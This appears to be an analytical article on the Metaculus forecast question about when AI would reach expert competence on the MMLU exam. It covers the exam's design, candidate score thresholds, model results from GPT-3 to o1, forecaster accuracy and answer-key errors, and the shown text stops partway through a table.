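# The Metaculus question on when AI would show competence on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across expert fields

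## What did the Metaculus question ask, and what does MMLU test?

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events and earn points for accuracy. In September 2020 it opened question 5276, on when AI would show competence on MMLU. MMLU is an exam of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", a paper released that same month, introduced the exam and gave it its name. It was designed for language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. For several years, AI companies routinely quoted MMLU scores when they released new models.

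### The Metaculus question

Anyone who writes a date question for Metaculus must state in advance what event would settle it, in a text called the resolution criteria. Forecasters then spread their probability over a range of dates, and Metaculus combines their answers into a community prediction. The site shows this prediction as a median date and two quartiles. Forecasters collectively think the event is as likely to happen before the median as after it. They put a quarter of the probability before the lower quartile and a quarter after the upper one. Once the event has happened or time has run out, the site issues a ruling on the outcome, called the resolution.

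A small example is *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline* (Barnett, 2020), a question by Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who wrote AI questions for the site. It covered SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2019. The question opened on 6 August 2020 and took forecasts until 1 November. The 37 forecasters' combined forecast was 11 March 2021. Metaculus resolved the question to 30 December 2020, about ten weeks earlier.

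A forecasting question can resolve to a date years before anyone rules on it. The Metaculus question reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), for example, resolves to the first date on which a talk, paper or press release publicly described the winning system and its capabilities, even if judges decide only later that the system qualified. If people disagree about whether it qualified, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

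Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) opened on 28 September 2020 and closes on 31 December 2040, which is also its scheduled resolution date. Forecasters can choose dates up to the end of 2039 or a single open-ended category for anything later. A surviving copy of the question's page lists 86 forecasters. The question is usually attributed to Barnett, which would fit with the SuperGLUE question he had opened about seven weeks earlier, but the author field is blank on that copy and on Metaculus' other surviving copy.

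Neither copy includes the resolution criteria, and no archived page with them has surfaced. The exact threshold is therefore unknown, as are any rules on which models were eligible and what they could have trained on.

The missing text may have defined "competency" as a certain average, a certain score in every subject, or both. It may have admitted only models that the public could use, or any model whose developer reported a score. It may also have excluded models that had trained on the exam's own questions, a problem that researchers call contamination. Question writers did consider such issues in 2020. The question that Our World in Data reproduces includes the SAT mathematics exam and allows fewer than ten past SAT papers in a system's training data. A later Metaculus question, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, has rules for MMLU itself. It excludes models that developers specifically trained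 on MMLU data. It accepts unreleased models if the score appears in a published paper or through an AI lab's official channels, and a named leaderboard settles doubtful cases. These rules don't show what question 5276 required, and its criteria may have been stricter, looser or vaguer.

### What is in the exam

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built the exam, described in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, because existing ones kept becoming too easy for models. The top models passed human performance on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, within about a year. SuperGLUE was meant to be harder, but models passed human performance on it about as quickly. Other tests of the time covered everyday common sense, which almost every child has. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted subjects that people have to study, partly because models were being trained on all of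 Wikipedia and thousands of books, and hardly anyone was testing what they had learned. They expected the exam to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free sources online. Some are practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination or for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for postgraduate admissions. Others come from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Because the questions were already on the open web, a model's training text could unintentionally include some of them.

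The students collected 15,908 questions. Of these, 14,080 make up the test itself, 1,543 are for adjusting a model's settings, and 285 (five per subject) serve as worked examples. The paper calls each of the 57 subjects a task, and every task has at least 100 test questions. Some fields are tested at more than one level. For example, the high school psychology questions resemble those on the Advanced Placement exams American pupils take, while the professional psychology questions draw on practice material for the psychologist licensing exam.

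In one of the high school mathematics questions, the candidate has to count the numbers in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but it is easy to get 75 by subtracting 25 from 100 and forgetting that the list includes both ends. The professional tasks are much harder. In one medical question, a surgeon removes a man's thyroid and ties off several bleeding vessels in the left side of his neck. Afterwards his blood calcium is 7.5 mg/dL, and the candidate has to work out from this and two other blood values which vessel the surgeon damaged.

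A model sits the exam without any special training for it. The tester gives it a line naming the subject, up to five example questions from that subject with their answers, the question it must answer, and then the word "Answer:". This is called few-shot testing, or zero-shot testing if there are no examples. In the original set-up, the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. It does not write out any reasoning. With four options, random guessing would score 25% on average, which is called the chance level.

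In 2020 most models scored at about that level. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, and the three smaller ones got between 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got 43.9% with worked examples and about 37.7% without. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters that its developers had tuned on other question-answering datasets, got 38.5%.

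GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject. It got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst tasks were scientific or mathematical subjects heavy on calculation. It also did badly on law and morality. Its confidence was a poor guide to where it would fail. On some tasks, the average probability it gave its chosen answers differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points.

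In the January 2021 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report that workers without specialist knowledge, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for small online jobs, scored 34.5%. They estimated that experts would score 89.8%. This estimate has become a common yardstick, but no group of experts ever sat the exam. For tasks drawn from a real exam with published results, the researchers used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which was around 87% for the medical licensing exam. They made what they call an educated guess for the rest, then averaged over the tasks.

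So the "expert" in this estimate is a composite of different high scorers, one for each subject, and some unstated part of the figure is guesswork. No single person would come near 89.8% across law, medicine, abstract algebra and the other subjects. But the standard may be too low for any one subject, because a 95th-percentile candidate in a licensing exam is not obviously the best a profession can offer. I would treat 89.8% as a rough estimate, accurate to within several points at best.

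### An average, a minimum and a correction for guessing

Metaculus has another question, number 5121, on when the first general AI system will arrive. It has drawn far more forecasters, about 1,800. To qualify, a system must pass four tests, one of which is MMLU. The others are a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell which participant is the machine, the assembly of a model Ferrari by robot, and a programming test called APPS.

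The MMLU requirement used to be stricter. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025), a survey of such questions dated 4 February 2025, quotes a clause requiring at least 75% on every task and a mean of 90% across all tasks. By 15 March 2026, only the 90% mean remained on Metaculus' page. The clause therefore changed in the roughly thirteen months between those dates, but no record of the exact day or explanation for the change has surfaced.

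These numbers may not apply to question 5276. Question 5121 refers to high competency at diverse fields of expertise, and the title of 5276 uses nearly the same words. One may have been based on the other, but similar wording is weak evidence that they share a threshold. The history of 5121 shows that a clause can change while the rest of the question stays the same.

The change made the requirement easier to meet, since any model that satisfies the old clause also satisfies the new one, but not vice versa. A model that scores 92% on 56 tasks and 55% on the remaining one has a mean of (56 × 92 + 55) / 57, or 91.4%, so it passes the new clause but fails the old one because of a single subject. Even if it got every question in that subject wrong, its mean would still be 90.4%. A mean over 57 tasks can hide complete ignorance of one of them, which seems a real defect when the system is supposed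 to be competent across diverse fields.

A task minimum is also flawed, because it is sensitive to luck. The smallest tasks have about 100 questions. Suppose a model would get 80% of all possible questions on a subject right, and the 100 in the exam are a random draw from them. It will then score below 75% about 9% of the time. With ten such subjects, the chance of falling short on at least one is around 60%. A model is therefore fairly sure to reach 75% on every subject only if its underlying accuracy is well above 75% on all of them.

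The word "mean" is also somewhat ambiguous. One can average the 57 task scores, so that each task counts for about 1.8% of the total, or pool all 14,080 questions, so that a task with 100 questions counts for only 0.7% and the largest tasks count for much more. The 43.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues report for GPT-3 is a weighted average, whereas question 5121 asks for a mean across tasks. The two will usually be close, but a model near a threshold could reach it on only one of them.

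All of these percentages include lucky guesses. If a candidate knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, getting a quarter of those right, the observed score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k*, with scores in percentage points, gives (score − 25) / 75. Under this assumption, a candidate who scores 80% knows (80 − 25) / 75, or about 73%, of the answers.

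| | Score | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3, largest size | 43.9% | 25.2% |
| Former task minimum in question 5121 | 75% | 66.7% |
| Estimated experts | 89.8% | 86.4% |
| Required mean in question 5121 | 90% | 86.7% |

The correction matters most at the bottom of the scale. GPT-3's 43.9% is nearly half the expert figure before the correction and well under a third after it. Near the top, the correction lowers scores by only three or four points. The formula assumes that a candidate either knows an answer or has no idea, which is rarely true of people and probably not of models. Someone who can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the formula will count part of that success as full knowledge.

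## When did forecasters expect the threshold to be met, and has it been?

Metaculus had not resolved the question by the middle of 2025, almost five years after it opened. On 4 July 2025, the median prediction from 86 forecasters was 28 July 2025, with quartiles of 5 November 2024 and 5 September 2026. Oddly, the lower quartile was already eight months in the past. Together, the forecasters gave only a 0.9% chance to dates after 2039.

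### The community prediction

No known copy of the page predates 2025, so the first median and the effect of GPT-4's release on the forecast are unknown. Metaculus probably has the early numbers. Its page lists 30 September 2020, two days after the question opened, as the date for a one-off accuracy score, which the site could hardly calculate without that day's forecasts.

The surviving record may cover as little as four months. In March 2025, a list of related questions on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) showed a median of 6 August 2025. In a second copy of question 5276, from either March or November 2025, Metaculus gives a median of August 2025, with quartiles in November 2024 and September 2026. March seems likelier, because the August median matches that month's list. Both copies show 86 forecasters, so apparently nobody new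 joined between them, and the median moved by only about nine days.

By 4 July, nearly half of the community's probability lay on dates that had already passed. One possible explanation is that most of the 86 forecasters made their predictions years earlier and never updated them. A forecast on Metaculus normally stays in the combined prediction until its author changes it, so the quartiles would have stayed the same even as those dates passed.

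Forecasters may instead have left probability on past dates because a model might already have met the criteria, and the question could then resolve to that earlier date.

The forecasts fit neglect much better than an expectation of backdating. Someone who expected a backdated ruling would have concentrated on the days when companies announced notable scores, most obviously those for GPT-4 in March 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. All three came before the lower quartile, so the community gave that whole period no more than a quarter of its probability. It put another quarter on the nine months up to late July 2025 and a third on the thirteen months after that, which looks like an ordinary forecast by people who thought the event was still some way off. The median also became slightly earlier after four more months without a resolution, when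 most forecasters who were watching would have moved their dates later. A few forecasters may still have had backdating in mind.

If so, the July 2025 median is something like an average of opinions from various unknown dates, perhaps mostly from 2023 or before. It is therefore weak evidence of what well-informed people believed in July 2025.

### The scores

GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. In March 2022, DeepMind reported 67.5% for Chinchilla, which Metaculus gives as the record for June 2022. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, well under half as many as GPT-3, but had trained on far more text. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022 with 540 billion parameters, scored 69.3%. Chinchilla and PaLM both answered in the original way, with five worked examples and no written reasoning.

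In October 2022, Google reported 75.2% for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further on more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. This score came from a different procedure, in which the model answered each question many times, writing out its reasoning first, and its most common answer counted. When it gave only a letter, it scored two or three points lower.

OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023 with five examples, a gain of about eleven points in five months. Nine months later, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04%. For each question, Gemini Ultra produced 32 chains of reasoning. If enough of their answers agreed, Google counted the majority answer, and otherwise it counted the model's direct answer. Google set the required level of agreement using the exam's separate validation questions. With five examples and a single direct answer, Gemini Ultra got 83.7%,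 below GPT-4's score.

The first widely reported score above 90% therefore depended on the sampling. It exceeded 90% by only 0.04 percentage points, or about six of the test's 14,080 questions. Chance alone would move such a score by around a quarter of a point if the exam had used a different set of similar questions. Within days, Microsoft researchers got 90.10% from GPT-4 with an elaborate prompting method that also combined many answers. That was almost four points above OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4, mainly because the testers questioned it differently.

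Later models needed less help. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 88.7%, the figure Ånestrand quotes. It saw no worked examples and wrote out its reasoning once per question. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 92.3% with one attempt per question.

The best score of 2025 or 2026 is harder to identify. DeepSeek reported 90.8% for R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI reported 90.2% for GPT-4.1 that April, both below o1's score. By then many developers had turned to harder exams. Ånestrand complained in February 2025 that most of the best models had no MMLU score. Newer models would very probably do at least as well as o1 if anyone tested them, but there is little room for improvement above 92%.

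### Three possible thresholds

Since the criteria of question 5276 are missing, the best alternative is to compare these scores with thresholds that forecasters are known to have used for the same exam. Two come from Metaculus' question on general AI, which used to require 75% on every task and a 90% mean, and now requires only the mean. The third comes from a bet.

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered in April 2022 to bet up to $1,000 against rapid progress in AI. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen by 1 January 2026, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably unload a dishwasher. Another of the events was a single model, or several models working together, reaching an average accuracy of more than 80.0% on every one of the 57 MMLU tasks.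 Matthew Barnett probably also wrote question 5276, so the bet may indicate what he meant by competence, but he wrote the bet a year and a half after the question and for another purpose.

A model cannot score at least 75% on every task if its average is below 75%, or above 80% on every task if its average is below 80%. Chinchilla, PaLM and Flan-PaLM therefore fail all three thresholds on their averages alone. From GPT-4 onwards, the average is less conclusive. In the table, "unclear" means that the average neither establishes nor rules out a pass.

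| Model | Average | How the model answered | 90% mean | 75% on every task and 90% mean | Above 80% on every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | 67.5% | Directly | No | No | No |
| PaLM, April 2022 | 69.3% | Directly | No | No | No |
| Flan-PaLM, October 2022 | 75.2% | Reasoning, many samples | No | No | No |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86.4% | Directly | No | No | Unclear |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 83.7% | Directly | No | No | Unclear |
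| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 90.04% | Reasoning, 32 samples | Yes, barely | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 88.7% | Reasoning, one answer | No | No | Unclear |
| o1, September 2024 | 92.3% | Reasoning, one answer | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

If an average of 90% was enough, Gemini Ultra met the threshold in December 2023. If sampling many answers did not count, o1 had met it by September 2024. Both dates are before the community's lower quartile, so on this reading the forecasters expected the event too late. Their median was nearly twenty months late if Gemini Ultra's result counts. Requiring public access to the model would make the dates slightly later, since Google opened Gemini Ultra to customers in February 2024 and OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024. Gemini Ultra passed 90% so narrowly that the result could depend on whether one averages over tasks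 or over questions.

The thresholds with a task minimum are harder to judge, and people argued about one of them as soon as GPT-4 came out. Barnett conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, two days after the release, because he expected to lose it, though he did not think he had lost yet. A commenter then argued that GPT-4 likely met the MMLU condition already. Barnett called this overconfident. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% across the 57 tasks, but he was sceptical that it had scored above 80% on every one. The commenter replied that GPT-5 or a specially trained GPT-4 would soon do so, which may well have been right but did not show that GPT-4 already had.

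Barnett's doubt was reasonable. GPT-4 could have averaged 86.4% overall while failing ten tasks, for example by scoring 70% on each of those and averaging 89.9% on the other 47. Even small variation between subjects could produce a failure. If task scores followed a bell curve around 86.4% with a standard deviation of six points, about eight of the 57 would fall below 80%. With a standard deviation of three points, about one would, and the chance of no failures would be around 40%. Real scores need not follow a bell curve, but they probably varied more than that. Hendrycks and colleagues described the models of 2020 as lopsided, and GPT-3's best and worst subjects were more than 40 points apart.

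A model could average 92.3%, as o1 did, and still fail some subjects. For example, it could score 60% on three subjects and about 94% on the rest. Only results for each subject can rule this out, and companies' headline figures do not include them.

Another difficulty is that some of the exam's official answers are wrong. If more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a candidate who answered every question correctly would be marked below 75% on it. To pass, a model would have to match some of the wrong answers, by luck or because it had seen them. One such subject could therefore keep a threshold of this kind from ever being met, however capable models became.

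Under the terms of their bet, Barnett and Besiroglu excluded any result that broke the rules of the original MMLU paper or came from a model that had trained on test questions. Models wrote no reasoning in the original set-up, so a strict reading would rule out the higher Gemini Ultra score and everything from o1. But the bet also allowed several models to work together, which suggests that Barnett and Besiroglu did not mind combining answers. Nobody had to decide which results counted, because Tamay Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. The bet ended without anyone establishing whether a model had passed 80% on all 57 tasks.

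People have tended to overlook this. About three years after the bet, another commenter wrote that its benchmark and mathematics conditions had all been met and only the two about the physical world remained unmet. The MMLU condition may have been met, but an average above 90% doesn't show that it was.

### The official status

Question 5276 was open in July 2025, more than three years after Chinchilla and PaLM and more than two after GPT-4. This contradicts the common claim that one of those models caused it to resolve early, and there is no sign that Metaculus had resolved the question and then reopened it. Chinchilla and PaLM are also implausible candidates because both averaged below 70% on the exam.

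The story may come from confusing question 5276 with a similar bet or with other Metaculus questions. Barnett conceded a bet with an MMLU threshold just after GPT-4's release. Metaculus also ran a series of questions on the best MMLU score at fixed dates, and these closed to forecasts in June 2025.

Metaculus did resolve a simpler question about MMLU. *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab will have a publicly* (2024) asked which company would have the public model with the highest score, and Metaculus resolved it in OpenAI's favour that day. Question 5276 stayed open even though several models had passed 90% by then. Its criteria may have included a minimum score on each task, which published averages could not confirm. Or perhaps the criteria were met and nobody asked for a ruling, which would not be surprising, since most of the question's 86 forecasters had stopped updating their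 forecasts. The open status alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

No copy of the question from 2026 has surfaced, so it is unclear whether it was still open in late 2026. All three dates in the July 2025 forecast have now passed. Metaculus has until the end of 2040 to resolve the question, and if the criteria allow backdating, it could do so in the 2030s and still give December 2023 as the answer.

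## How well did forecasters predict MMLU scores?

Nobody can score the forecasts on question 5276 until Metaculus resolves it. But other forecasters predicted the best MMLU score as of a fixed date, and the published results show how accurate they were.

### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started the longest-running of these efforts in August 2021, when he commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best MMLU score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt reviewed the effort in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

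The forecasters' central forecast for June 2022 was 57.1%. The actual figure, Chinchilla's 67.5%, fell outside their 90% interval. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, noted in 2023 that the forecasters had rated such a score incredibly unlikely. DeepMind's Gopher model had already passed the central forecast in December 2021, when it scored 60.0%, four months after the forecasters made their predictions.

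The contest offered only about $20 in prize money per participant per question, and Hypermind's software limited how widely people could spread their probability. One participant later estimated a 40% chance that his interval would have included the MMLU result if the software had let him make it wider. That limit may explain the narrow interval, but it doesn't explain why the central forecast was ten points too low.

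Forecasters did worse in the second round. Forecasts for June 2023 closed on 14 August 2022, when Chinchilla's score was already public, and the median forecast in July was 72.5%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, again far outside the predicted range. A commenter on Steinhardt's review asked whether some forecasts had not been updated since the year before, a problem that probably also affected question 5276. Another commenter, who had taken part, suspected that Hypermind's display of the current record pulled less informed people's forecasts down towards it.

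### Forecasts from the summer of 2022

After the first round, Steinhardt spent about an hour with his research group making his own forecast, which he registered on 17 July 2022. They noticed that the two best models had different strengths. Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, scored 75.0% on MMLU's 19 science and mathematics tasks, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A single model with both sets of strengths would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, over Chinchilla's average, raising the record to 74.2%.

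From there Steinhardt estimated a year's further progress in two ways. Other improvements already known to researchers might add five points, for a total of about 79%. Alternatively, scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and three quarters of that pace for twelve months would add 10.8 points, for a total of 85%. He leaned towards 83%, then lowered it to 82% because there might be no record-breaking language model that year. About 1.7 such models had been appearing each year. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%.

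Steinhardt put the middle half of his probability between 77% and 89%. The result was at his 66th percentile, so he had given about a one-in-three chance to a higher score. He had expected most of the gain to come from larger models, and it did, though he later thought he had slightly underrated how much size would help. His generous starting point also raised the forecast, because he started from a combined model that nobody had built. Applying the same slowed trend to the real record of 67.5% would have given only 78%.

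On 4 July 2022, Metaculus opened its own series on the best MMLU score. On the day Steinhardt registered his forecast, the Metaculus crowd's distribution was very close to his but slightly higher, and he judged that it had done slightly better. He had looked at it before settling on his number, so the two forecasts weren't fully independent.

A surviving Metaculus page shows a far more precise forecast for June 2023, with a median of 86.61% and quartiles of 85.59% and 87.92%. This precision deserves little credit because the forecast, though undated, appears to be the last one before the question closed, and OpenAI had published GPT-4's score of 86.4% in March. After that, forecasters only had to judge whether another model would beat a known score within three and a half months.

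The crowd's longer-range forecasts from July 2022, eight months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, are more impressive. Its medians were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025, and the best published scores by those dates were about 90% and 92.3%. But there is less room for error near the top of the scale, and anyone who expected models to roughly match the estimated expert score would also have come close.

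| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted for | Median | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | August 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind | July 2022 | June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | June 2023 | 82% | 86.4% |
| Metaculus | Probably after March 2023 | June 2023 | 86.61% | 86.4% |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2024 | 88% | About 90% |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2025 | 93% | 92.3% |

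Around the same time, a larger group of 169 people made forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events of all kinds. They forecast the best MMLU score for 2024 and 2030, so their answers can't be compared directly with GPT-4's score in 2023.

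The organisers later published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts had given a 25% probability to the MMLU outcome that occurred, and the superforecasters had given it 7.2%. Outcomes given a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, so the experts' forecast was not clearly bad, though the superforecasters' was much worse.

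Both groups also underestimated AI on the tournament's three other resolved questions of this kind, which covered competition mathematics, reading comprehension and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across all four questions, the experts assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters assigned them 9.7%. These errors are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be, because general improvements in language models raised all the results together.

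Steinhardt reached a similar view of the two groups in August 2023, before their forecasts resolved. He used the latest Metaculus forecast for 2024 in place of the actual result. It gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts along with the others, and he used only two benchmarks.

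The commenter who had taken part in the Hypermind contest was also in the tournament. He wrote that he had skipped its MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

### The bet against rapid progress

Barnett and Besiroglu offered their bet in April 2022, about two weeks after DeepMind reported Chinchilla's score. They were responding to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They offered one version at even odds that ran until January 2026, and another that ran until January 2030, with odds of three to one in their favour. They would lose either version only if at least two of the seven events happened, so the MMLU condition alone could not make them lose.

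Two people accepted. A commenter called Tomás B. took the 2026 version, with $500 at stake on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, betting $1,500 against $500 that at least two of the events would happen. At those stakes, Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Barnett said when he took this bet that he was more likely to lose than win. He accepted it because the odds were good, so it is poor evidence that he thought these achievements were out of reach by 2030.

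The small number of takers is also hard to interpret. Several commenters pointed out that someone who saw a 30% chance of imminent danger could still sensibly refuse a bet that was favorable only to people who put the chance above 50% or 75%. Others said that money would be worth little to them if the danger they feared arrived.

Barnett changed his mind in stages. At the end of June 2022, Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the previous record was 6.9%. A score above 90% on MATH was another of the bet's seven events. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. He said this was mostly because he had finally looked through the MATH problems and found many of them easy. By November he thought he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded in December.

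Barnett later called the bet a really bad one to make, even for someone who expected AI to progress fairly slowly. He admitted that he had not extrapolated the trend in MMLU scores, which pointed to more than 90% within a few years. He also admitted that he had thought guessing would score 20%, when it scores 25%, and he now believed that a score of 80% would not show high competency in any subject.

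The first mistake mattered much more. From GPT-3 in July 2020 to Chinchilla in March 2022, the best score without special training rose from 43.9% to 67.5%, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace the average would reach 90% in about nineteen months, in the autumn of 2023, and at half that pace by mid-2025. Anyone who extrapolated this trend in April 2022 would have seen that the MMLU condition could well be met before 2026, even with the bet's minimum score for every task.

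The error about guessing barely changes what an 80% score means. Correcting for guessing turns 80% into 75% if the chance level is 20%, compared with 73% if it is 25%.

A commenter disagreed with Barnett's new view that 80% was a low bar, noting that average human raters score far below it. Both could be right, since 80% in one subject may be modest for a specialist, but hardly anyone could manage it in all 57. Neither point helps much with predicting when a model will reach 80%, because models had been improving steadily on an exam that most people would fail.

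Extrapolating trends also did well in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants could not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Combining participants' forecasts made them considerably more accurate, but there was still no sign that they beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 resolved questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. The simple rules did well partly because many of those questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the results may overstate how well the rules predict AI benchmarks.

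Commenters discussing the bet erred in both directions. One predicted that no model would meet the MMLU condition even by 2030, arguing that some of the subjects had too little structured data. Another expected all seven events, including the dishwasher robot, by 2024.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

In Steinhardt's first contest, Hypermind's forecasters overestimated progress on a test of recognising images that someone has subtly altered to fool models. They expected models to score 70.4% by June 2022, but the best model reached 66.6%. Planned Obsolescence reports that machine learning researchers' predictions in a 2016 survey were reasonably well calibrated overall, although language abilities arrived earlier than they expected and game-playing and robotics later.

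Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no significant overall tendency for the forecasts to be too high or too low. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

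These two errors roughly cancelled out, but they may not concern the same thing. Prieto notes that some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. His review therefore supports the narrower claim that Metaculus forecasters of that period tended to underestimate benchmark scores. An earlier review of 64 AI questions, from July 2021, had found weak signs that forecasters instead expected progress too soon.

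The forecasts in Prieto's review weren't very accurate. He used a score on which spreading probability evenly over the whole range earns zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all of Metaculus' resolved questions with numerical answers, and about three in ten scored below zero. Metaculus had published its own analysis of all its AI questions, in which its forecasts clearly beat such naive baselines. It objected to a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were near chance, saying the claim relied on a small subset of them. In both analyses, forecasters did better than chance on AI but worse than they usually did on other subjects.

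Forecasts for 2025 were closer to the actual results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of that year.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
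| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Two medians were almost exact, two were too low, and one, the 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified, was too high. Some respondents argued that benchmark scores approach the ceiling quickly once they start to climb, as they had on MMLU, and so predicted a very high score here too. But when Epoch AI ran many models on SWE-bench Verified, the models together solved only 87% of the problems, so the forecast implied that a single model would do slightly better than all of them combined.

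The forecast for Cybench, by contrast, was too low, and Epoch AI gives two likely reasons. Some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend, which was also Barnett's mistake. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were good at cyberattacks.

These were not the same people who made the 2022 forecasts, so their results don't show that forecasters in general had learned from 2022. Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest, a publication about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI thinks they probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else in the world. Even so, they predicted combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

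People who expected even faster progress overestimated it by more on software. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to predict benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion for the whole year, so nobody can fully score the answers before January 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the 2025 survey, has given an early assessment of her own forecasts. She works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models and measures them by how long a human expert would need for the programming tasks they can complete about half the time. In January 2026 the record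 was just under five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Her benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high, but in Planned Obsolescence (2026), only a month after making her 2026 forecasts, she wrote that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

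## Does a high MMLU score show expert competence?

In most subjects, a perfect expert would lose very few marks because of MMLU's wrong official answers. In two subjects, they would lose enough marks to matter for any threshold that applies to every subject.

### Errors in the answer key

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-check 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects. The experts judged whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option was the official answer. They traced questions to their original sources where possible, and otherwise looked for evidence in textbooks and on government websites. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

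An expert can still get the mark despite many of these faults, by working out what a badly worded question means or by picking the option that counts when two are correct. But an expert who answers correctly always loses the mark when the official answer is wrong. This affects 1.42% of questions, so wrong official answers would still allow an average of about 98.6%, which is above 90%.

Wrong official answers matter more when the requirement is a minimum score in every subject, because they are concentrated in two subjects. In virology, the worst subject, the checkers found faults in 57 of 100 questions, and 33 of those had a wrong official answer (the paper's text gives 30 in one place). Many of these questions were fairly simple, such as identifying the description of a pandemic, so the mistakes were probably made when someone copied the material from a textbook. College chemistry had 21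 wrong official answers in 100, and no other subject had more than six.

Gema and colleagues also report ten leading models' scores in these subjects, both on all questions and on only the questions without faults. The table shows five of the models, with a perfect expert for comparison.

| | Virology, all questions | Virology, sound questions | College chemistry, all questions | College chemistry, sound questions |
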